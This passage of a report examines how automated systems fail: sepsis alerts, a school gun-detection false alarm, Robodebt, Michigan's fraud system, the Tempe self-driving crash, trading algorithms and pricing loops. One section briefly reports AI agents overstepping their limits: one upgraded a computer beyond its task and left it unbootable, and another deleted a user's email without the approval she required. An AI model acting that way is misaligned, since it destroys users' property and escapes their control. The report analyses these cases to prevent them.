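Muting can hide the alert that matters because patients who later develop sepsis are often ill enough to trigger a false alert first. Suppose a patient's score reaches 27 at eight in the morning and triggers an alert. A nurse examines him, finds no sign of sepsis and dismisses the alert, which mutes further alerts until four. His score jumps to 60 at one o'clock, two hours before he becomes septic, but nobody is alerted.

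The figure of 0.53 may overstate the harm, since a nurse may watch a patient more closely after one alert. A hospital could also let a large rise in the score override the mute. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study also simulated eight hours of muting, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low.

One problem with counting individual predictions is that the result depends on how far ahead the researchers look. At Michigan, staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 4 hours, 35 for one within 12 hours, and 8 for one at any time during the stay. The Boston analysis counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, even though it may be more useful than one an hour before. Another problem is that patients with long stays contribute far more predictions than those who go home the same day.

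The Boston figure of 0.62 may not hold elsewhere either. In the larger study, the model had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 across four health systems when the researchers evaluated individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon. Those health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the general version. The Boston researchers also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission, which may be a harder test because it doesn't compare new arrivals with patients who have been recovering for a week.

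A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably count patients. If it plans to interrupt a nurse each time a score crosses the threshold, it should count the interruptions.

### Whether alerts help patients

None of these figures measures whether alerts save lives. The best-known evidence that alerts might do so comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review, reports that TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and had a PPV of about 27 per cent. In 2022 Adams and colleagues compared septic patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation.

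This is a large difference, but prompt confirmation may not have caused it. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect, and 1,000 septic patients are on quiet wards and 1,000 on busy ones. On the quiet wards, staff confirm 80 per cent of alerts promptly and 12 per cent of patients die. On the busy wards, they confirm 40 per cent promptly and 18 per cent die. Of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 168 die (14 per cent), compared with 132 of the other 800 (16.5 per cent). The 2.5-point gap arises only because patients on quiet wards are both more likely to have their alerts confirmed promptly and less likely to die.

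The TREWS researchers could adjust for how ill the patients were, as far as the records showed, but adjusting for how busy or attentive the staff were is much harder. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the comparison can't show how the same patients would have done in a hospital without TREWS.

A randomised trial avoids these problems. Tarabichi and colleagues published one in 2022 from MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland, which used version 1 of Epic's model. Some 600 patients had scores that crossed the threshold, and for about half of them the software displayed a sepsis flag and notified the department's pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and had slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

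The trial was small and took place in one department, but it suggests that even a poor model can help if its alerts go to someone who will act on them. There is little other evidence of this quality. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of sepsis models and found that most of the evidence was retrospective, which left the benefit to patients uncertain.

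### A gun alert at a school

Outside medicine, an incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how an alert can cause harm after people have correctly dismissed it. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student holding a crisp packet.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a member of the county police department had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police pointed guns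 at the student and handcuffed him.

The state's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, but reported not noticing the cancellation until after speaking to the police. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation message.

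Under the school system's procedure, only its safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police. The principal received alerts "for awareness purposes", but an alert about a gun at one's own school is hard to treat as background information. The message also became more certain as people passed it on, from an image Omnilert had sent for review to a report to officers of a person with a weapon.

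The superintendent said Omnilert's gun detection program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. That is fair if its job was to send anything resembling a gun to trained reviewers. But fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts in the county had required a call to the police. Because staff have to dismiss nearly all alerts, a cancellation needs to be at least as noticeable as an alert.

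The student and three others sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the suit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the principal has said they had not seen it. The students' lawyer said the county had 12 false alerts a day. If he is right, each of the system's roughly 7,000 cameras produces a false alert about once every 19 months on average, so a week-long test of a few cameras would probably have found none.

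### Introducing an alert

An organisation can find many of these problems by starting with a silent trial, in which the component runs on live data but nobody sees or acts on its output. The Boston hospitals were doing this when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. A silent trial also measures accuracy more cleanly, because alerts that staff see can change the outcome they predict. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient may count as septic partly because of the alert, which makes the model look better. The model can also look worse than it is, because an alert that leads to treatment in time to prevent sepsis looks like a false alarm.

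A silent trial has to run long enough to include around 370 septic patients if a hospital wants to estimate a sensitivity of about 60 per cent to within 5 points either way. At a prevalence of 3.3 per cent, that takes about 11,000 hospitalisations. The trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, including whether they will trust them too readily (automation bias).

The organisation can then use the trial's records to choose its own threshold. For each possible threshold, it works out how many real cases the alerts would have caught, how early, and how many of those cases the staff had not already noticed. It should also check the results for groups such as older patients, who may account for most of the false alerts.

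The best threshold depends on how many alerts people have time to act on. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals. The simulation measured how many patients who needed care received it when staff could attend to only a limited number. With commonly used thresholds, up to 40 per cent fewer of these patients received care than with the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 could do up to 22.8 per cent better than one with an AUC of 0.826, because AUC covers every possible threshold and a hospital uses only a few.

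Before switching the alerts on, the hospital should count how many each person would receive per shift, after any muting. A hospital-wide daily average can hide overload in the emergency department, which receives many of the sepsis alerts because they are most frequent just after patients arrive. If no threshold catches enough cases without producing more alerts than staff can handle, the hospital should leave the alerts off or send them to people with more time.

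On every shift, a named person or their deputy should receive each alert and decide whether to act on it or cancel it. Other people should hear about it only after that decision, unless they have something to do in the meantime. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County's schools review how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. It would be safer still if a cancellation replaced the original alert on every screen. To test this, the safety office can send a practice alert one evening, cancel it two minutes later, and find out who would still have called the police.

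Once the alerts are live, the organisation should measure what happens to people after staff act on an alert. A hospital could introduce the alerts on a few randomly chosen wards at a time and compare those wards with the rest. It would record the time to antibiotics and the number of deaths, along with harms such as unnecessary antibiotics and delays in other patients' care.

A hospital evaluating sepsis alerts should count deaths among all its patients, not only those diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose that before the alerts begin, 15 of every 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. After they begin, 15 of 100 similar patients still die, but the alerts also lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in 50 milder cases that they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections. One of those 50 patients dies, who would have died anyway. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 15 per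 cent to under 11 per cent, although the alerts haven't saved anyone.

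## Checking whether the specification says what the work requires

A component can do damage because its rule leaves out part of the job, even when it measures the right thing, interprets its situation correctly and reaches the right person. Requirements known to the people who do the work often don't reach the people who write the rule.

Suppose a library employs a clerk to chase overdue books. The written procedure is to send a reminder after 14 days and a bill for £15 after 60. The library then replaces her with a program that follows the procedure exactly. In its first month, the program bills a woman in hospital, whom the clerk would have left alone. It refers a nine-year-old to a debt collector, because nobody thought it necessary to write down that the library doesn't send debt collectors after children. It charges £15, the average price of a book, for a £4 paperback and for an £80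 atlas. It bills 30 people for books that are back on the shelves.

The clerk used to look on the shelves before she billed anyone. The procedure didn't mention this check because its author was describing the bill, and the check was only a step the clerk took before issuing it. An organisation can easily make this kind of omission when it automates a job, because an unwritten duty disappears along with the person who performed it.

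### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. A royal commission (a public inquiry) reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the report's overview, which describes the scheme and the manual process it replaced.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy was a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy and, if that didn't resolve it, required the employer to supply details of each payment.

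Under Robodebt, the system asked recipients in writing to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid. But the Social Security Act bases a person's entitlement on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

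Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Three people each earn A$26,000 in a year. Each claims the full benefit for the last 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and declares no income. Averaging their earnings over the year gives each person an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$50, so each appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights.

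| When the person earned the A$26,000 | Actual income per fortnight on benefit | Actual overpayment | Debt found by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim began | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Evenly through the year | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Entirely during the claim | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

The first person owes nothing but gets a bill for A$6,435, including the scheme's 10 per cent penalty. The third person avoids repaying A$650, before the penalty. If their employers all gave the full year as the period of work, the system has identical data on all three people, so no formula could distinguish them. Somebody has to ask for the payslips, and Robodebt had removed the officers who did that.

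Specification failure describes this error better than context blindness does, because the Act already required the use of actual fortnightly income and the designers left that requirement out. Context blindness is also a possible label, since the averaging rule would be correct if everybody earned the same amount every fortnight.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the practice, was in much the same position as the first person in the table. An Austaxpolicy article quotes her evidence to the commission. She had worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment for the other six. The department had averaged her wages over all twelve months.

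Some of the system's other errors look like ordinary malfunctions. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Amato would still have received her bill if programmers had corrected all of these errors.

The designers had reason to expect that averaging would be the normal result. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Some letters went to old addresses. People who logged on and confirmed their annual earnings got no warning that the system would then average those earnings. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online scheme.

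In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The Federal Court declared the same in Amato's case that November, and the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone. According to the commission, the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion in total, against about 433,000 people. The commission's write-off figure may therefore include debts that people had already repaid.

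Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that members of a class action separately received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. About 125,000 claimants will receive an average of A$3,800 each from this amount, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026.

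SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Some of the people pursued under the scheme went without food, and some died by suicide.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged wages, and its program had a second omission, in how it defined fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claims with employers' records. In many cases, MiDAS made the finding of fraud and set the penalty without human review.

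A mismatch between two records doesn't establish fraud, which requires intent. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She had to report her income weekly, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference between the figures as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

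An early review found that 93 per cent of the automatic decisions it examined were wrong. It covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the completed review, which covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then taken over, or about 70 per cent overall.

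A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that the person had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. Other reversals came from cases where the agency had spread wages over a whole quarter. These made up 72 per cent of reversals in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim count of the cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some people who had worked while claiming probably benefited too. The 85 per cent therefore measures how often the agency could not support a finding of fraud.

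### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. In its 2019 report, the NTSB found that the software had not been designed to account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, even though they showed that she was walking steadily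 across the road.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake hard, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. By a rough estimate, braking at once, at the 7 metres per second squared the system allowed, would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour.

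The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The specification still matters, because the car had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

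Every driver knows that people cross wherever they like. The requirement was easy to miss, perhaps because people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows.

### Instructions to software agents

The specification for a software agent may be only a sentence or two typed in a hurry. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools and unclear task definitions among the causes of incidents. A request for a concise summary, for example, is much more open to interpretation than a request for a three-sentence one.

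In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it, and then went away. By his account, the agent connected, decided to upgrade the machine's software, and changed the settings that control how it starts, after which the computer would no longer boot. He had not told the agent to stop once it had connected.

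An instruction can also lose a condition after someone has written it correctly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X what happened when she gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. She had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting her messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

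The agent was following the instructions it still had. The step that condensed them arguably malfunctioned if someone had specified what it must keep. To settle such a question, an investigator needs both what the user first typed and the exact text the agent was working from when it acted. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators.

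### Whether Robodebt was a failure of software at all

Many people would object that policy and officials failed in Robodebt, and that the computer only did the calculations. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the machine did not fail, and that people lacked judgement about its limits.

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

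The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. The published headings of the Federal Court of Australia's settlement judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), include "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence".

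A clerk with a calculator who followed the same rule would also have produced false debts. This happened in 2015, when the department ran a manual version of the scheme that relied on employers' figures if people didn't respond. So the objection is right about where the unlawful rule came from.

But the scheme depended on automation. It was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. According to the royal commission, handling most cases online without officers was critical to the predicted savings. Automation also removed the people most likely to notice that a debt was wrong. The commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

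iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes the system as extremely rigid and unable to depart from the actions its rules defined. An officer who learned that someone had been a student since January could have disregarded the average, although a manager might then have objected.

The Michigan figures give a rough idea of how much such people can help. The agency later reversed 85 per cent of the findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of those an investigator had handled. The comparison is imperfect because the cases that went to investigators may have been different to begin with. The 44 per cent figure also suggests that adding a person is far from enough when that person applies the same bad rule.

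Officials were therefore responsible for the rule, and automation was much of the reason it was applied so widely. If an organisation only disciplined those officials, honest ones could still repeat the mistake by leaving out the payslip check because nobody had told them about it.

### Tracing rules to requirements

One way to find such omissions is to trace every rule in the component to the requirement it is meant to serve, and then to trace every requirement back to a rule. The first direction exposes rules without a basis, and the second exposes duties that nobody has assigned. For Robodebt, a few lines of the result might have looked like this:

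| What the system did | What the work required | What tracing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a year's income evenly over fortnights | Use of the income actually earned in each fortnight | The rule contradicts the requirement |
| Raised a debt when someone did not reply | Evidence that the person owed money | Silence is not evidence |
| Added a 10 per cent penalty | Proof that the person had failed to report income | No step establishes this |
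| Nothing | Payment details from the employer where the records disagree | A duty has disappeared |

For the last line, someone has to list what the staff did before the automation, including the steps that no manual mentions. In a related recommendation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) said that an agency that intends to leave a group of people out of a compliance process should document the criteria, and that the technical specification should normally include the mechanism that excludes them. Otherwise a policy document can include an exemption that the program doesn't implement.

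Tracing a specification to a requirement is reliable only if the requirement is stated correctly. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules and concluded that they accurately captured "the legislative and policy requirements". The Department of Social Services had given him a new legal opinion that supported averaging, and had explained away its own earlier advice. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Whoever does the tracing should therefore work from the Act, contract or clinical guideline itself, and not rely on the project team's interpretation.

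### Working hard cases by hand

The people who know the work can also take real cases, decide each one by hand from the full evidence, and compare their answers with those the specification would give. This needs no code, so they can do it before anyone builds the component. A dozen files with payslips, including those of a student, a casual worker and someone who changed jobs, would have been enough to show that averaging incomes gave wrong answers.

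The cases should be ones that staff remember as difficult, because a small random sample will probably miss rare exceptions. Twenty cases chosen at random will include an exception that affects one person in five about 99 times in 100, but they will miss one that affects one person in 500 about 96 times in 100. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the rule goes wrong overall, which can't be estimated from difficult cases alone.

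The old decision in a closed file may also have been wrong, so reviewers should work out the answer from the evidence before they look at what the organisation decided. For an agent, the equivalent is to try the instruction on a full-size copy of the real inbox or database, since Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the problem.

### Asking the people who handle exceptions

Front-line workers know about exceptions that never reach a manager. Asking them whether a proposed rule is correct may not reveal these, because most rules sound reasonable. It is probably more useful to ask when they last departed from the procedure, and why. The library clerk might not think of her walk to the shelves as a requirement, but she would remember the last time it saved someone from a bill.

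The royal commission recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, engage in "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when it designs new programs, and give staff a way to report problems afterwards. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time in frontline service.

Workers may defend habits that serve nobody, or say little if the program is going to replace them. They also see only part of what happens to the people they deal with. An officer might not know that a recipient is afraid to ask a former employer for payslips, but a welfare charity would. The Robodebt designers consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare. The Australian Council of Social Service identified the averaging problem, among others, when it wrote to the minister in December 2016, but by then the system was sending 20,000 notices a week.

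### Stating what must never happen

A short list of forbidden results can catch failures whose causes nobody has foreseen. "Never raise a debt from averaged income alone" would have protected Amato even if nobody had thought of students who start in January. For the Tempe car, the rule might have been never to keep driving towards something in the road just because the software can't classify it. The hazard analysis described later in this report is a systematic way to build such a list.

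Where possible, something outside the component should enforce the prohibition. Yue's instruction to wait was part of the text that the agent condensed, so it could be lost. If her email account had let the agent label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

Prohibitions have drawbacks, and they can conflict. A car that brakes for every unidentified object will stop for plastic bags, and other cars may run into it. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid this kind of sudden braking. A useful list of prohibitions is therefore short and not so broad that the component never acts. The people who write it should decide in advance which rule gives way when two conflict.

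### Why no specification is complete

These checks will find many omissions, but they can't produce a complete specification. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they study, have changed jobs or have moved house, give more than a million combinations. Nobody can consider them all, and each new exception may interact with the others.

The wording of a specification can also leave unclear which cases it covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A longer definition would settle some of these cases, but its own words would raise new ones. When a child arrives with a toy car, a park keeper can consider the rule's purpose, while a program with a fixed list of vehicles can't. A language model can also take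 the purpose into account, but it may infer it wrongly, and the person who wrote the rule may not find out.

An organisation should therefore expect some decisions to be wrong even when the component follows its specification, and give people a way to reverse them. The right to appeal is not much use by itself, and a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works. People appealed only 4,955 of the Michigan fraud cases from this period, or about 7 per cent. The agency later reversed some 70 per cent of the 62,784 cases that were not appealed.

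People can appeal a decision only if they know about it and understand it. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people accused of fraud, who therefore couldn't appeal in time. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. A usable notice would have shown the assumed income for each fortnight, so that Amato could have pointed to the months when she wasn't working.

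The person who hears the appeal must be free to depart from the rule, since applying it again will give the same answer. Debt collection should also stop until the appeal is decided. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this.

Successful appeals should then lead to a change in the rule. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside Robodebts because averaging income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The commission recommended publishing the significant decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney considers that later reforms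 protect individual rights better and show some promise against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes.

An appeal can't reverse some actions. A refund corrects a false debt but doesn't undo the years someone spent worrying about it, and nothing could undo the collision in Tempe. A component should need stronger evidence, or a person's approval, before it does something permanent. Designers can also make some actions less permanent. For example, an email agent could hold messages in a folder for 30 days before deleting them, which would give the owner time to notice an exception that nobody had written down.

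## Estimating how speed and scale enlarge an error

Some wrong decisions will get past every check described so far. The damage they do depends largely on how many of them a component makes before someone stops it. A rough estimate is

harm = actions per minute × share wrong × loss per wrong action × minutes until stopped.

A hypothetical clerk at a water company sends 10 bills an hour and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Each mistake costs £20 to put right, and her supervisor notices the problem after 80 working hours. By then she has sent 800 bills, 40 of them wrong, and the harm is £800. A program that replaces her sends 100 bills a minute and gets only 1 per cent wrong. The supervisor notices the problem after one eight-hour day. By then the program has sent 48,000 bills, 480 of them wrong, and the harm is £9,600. The program would have to stop within 40 minutes to do no more harm than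 the clerk.

Automation nearly always raises the number of actions per minute and often lowers the share that are wrong, which can be a clear improvement if the amount of work is fixed. With only 800 bills to send, the program would finish in eight minutes, get eight wrong and cost the company £160. The harm grows when cheap processing leads an organisation to process far more cases, as when Robodebt sent as many notices in a week as officers had once reviewed in a year.

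Automation can also shorten the time until an error stops. An automatic brake reacts sooner than a driver. One correction to the billing program fixes every later bill, whereas 50 clerks with different bad habits would each need retraining. Identical mistakes are also easier to recognise as a pattern.

The estimate can be too low because its terms affect one another. Wrong actions may trigger further wrong actions, or overwhelm the people who are supposed to stop them. Each one may also cost more than the last, as when a sale pushes down a price that has already fallen. Even so, the formula is useful before a release, when a designer can turn it round:

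minutes available = largest acceptable harm ÷ (actions per minute × share wrong × loss per wrong action).

If the answer is a few seconds, the component needs an automatic stop.

### A selling program without a price limit

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, the S&P 500 share index was down 4.35 per cent at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58 per cent by 2:47.

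The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. that day, when investors were already worried about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

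The rule treats high trading volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, were buying the contracts and reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the selling program responded by placing more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes.

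A simplified calculation shows when such a rule feeds on itself. Let B be the number of contracts that other investors trade each minute for their own reasons, S the number that the program sells, and k the number of times that traders resell each of those within the minute. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (B + (1 + k)S).

If B is 10,000 and nobody resells anything, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If traders resell each contract five times, its sales settle at about 1,960 a minute. If they resell each contract eleven times, each contract the program sells leads it to sell 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 more a minute later, so its selling speeds up until the order is complete.

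By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

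The program did not malfunction, since it did what its user had chosen. It relied on a wrong signal, because it used volume as a measure of willing buyers, and its specification left out the price. It is less clear how much of the crash it caused. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit" and pointed out that sellers were already struggling to find buyers. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The selling program was probably one cause among several, but a price limit would have kept it from selling into the worst of the fall.

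### The same multiplier on a malfunction

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 began with a coding and installation error. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the setting that had switched that function on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

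When the market opened, orders with that setting started the old function on the eighth server. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was full. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so now it never stopped. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

This works out at about 89,000 trades a minute with an average loss of $115, or roughly $10 million lost a minute. To keep the loss below $1 million, Knight would have had to stop the server within six seconds.

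Knight had chances to act sooner. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted trades also built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Knight ended with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

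An automatic limit could have reduced the harm both at Knight and in the Flash Crash, because the number of orders or the price can trigger it even when nobody knows why the component is misbehaving. An organisation can therefore set limits on speed and volume before working out which of the earlier failure modes it faces.

### Two rules that raised each other's prices

In 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for over a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules that the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using (The Register, 2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

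Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Lu quotes Eisen's guess that bordeebook did not own a copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. Bordeebook would then need a margin, because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

Together the rules multiply the price each day by

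0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which is a rise of about 27 per cent. After n days the price is 1.268ⁿ times what it was. A book that began at $35.54 would pass $23 million in about eight weeks. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* gives one of the prices Eisen recorded, $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds of the calculation turn this into the peak of $23,698,655.93 almost exactly. The price reached that peak on 18 April, when profnath noticed and brought it down, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

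The prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Because profnath's multiplier was 0.9983, any markup above 0.17 per cent by the other seller would have been enough. Testing either program against a competitor's fixed price would not have revealed the problem. The harm was small because hardly anyone would pay millions for the book by mistake, but the same loop between two programs that buy automatically could be expensive. A ceiling at, say, five times the last price anyone paid would have stopped the book's price from rising within days, though it might also block a justified price increase for a rare book.

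### When many organisations use one model

Errors can also spread because many organisations use the same component. Suppose that 100,000 suitable people each apply to five firms, and that each firm wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the firms' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so on average one person is rejected by every firm. If all five use one model that makes the same mistake about the same person every time, every firm rejects the same 10,000 people.

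The firms make 50,000 wrong rejections in either case, so the simple harm estimate is the same for both unless the loss per rejection differs. It should differ, because someone rejected by every firm has no job, while someone rejected by one can work for another. But the shared model leaves 90 per cent of applicants with no wrong rejections, compared with 59 per cent when the firms err independently.

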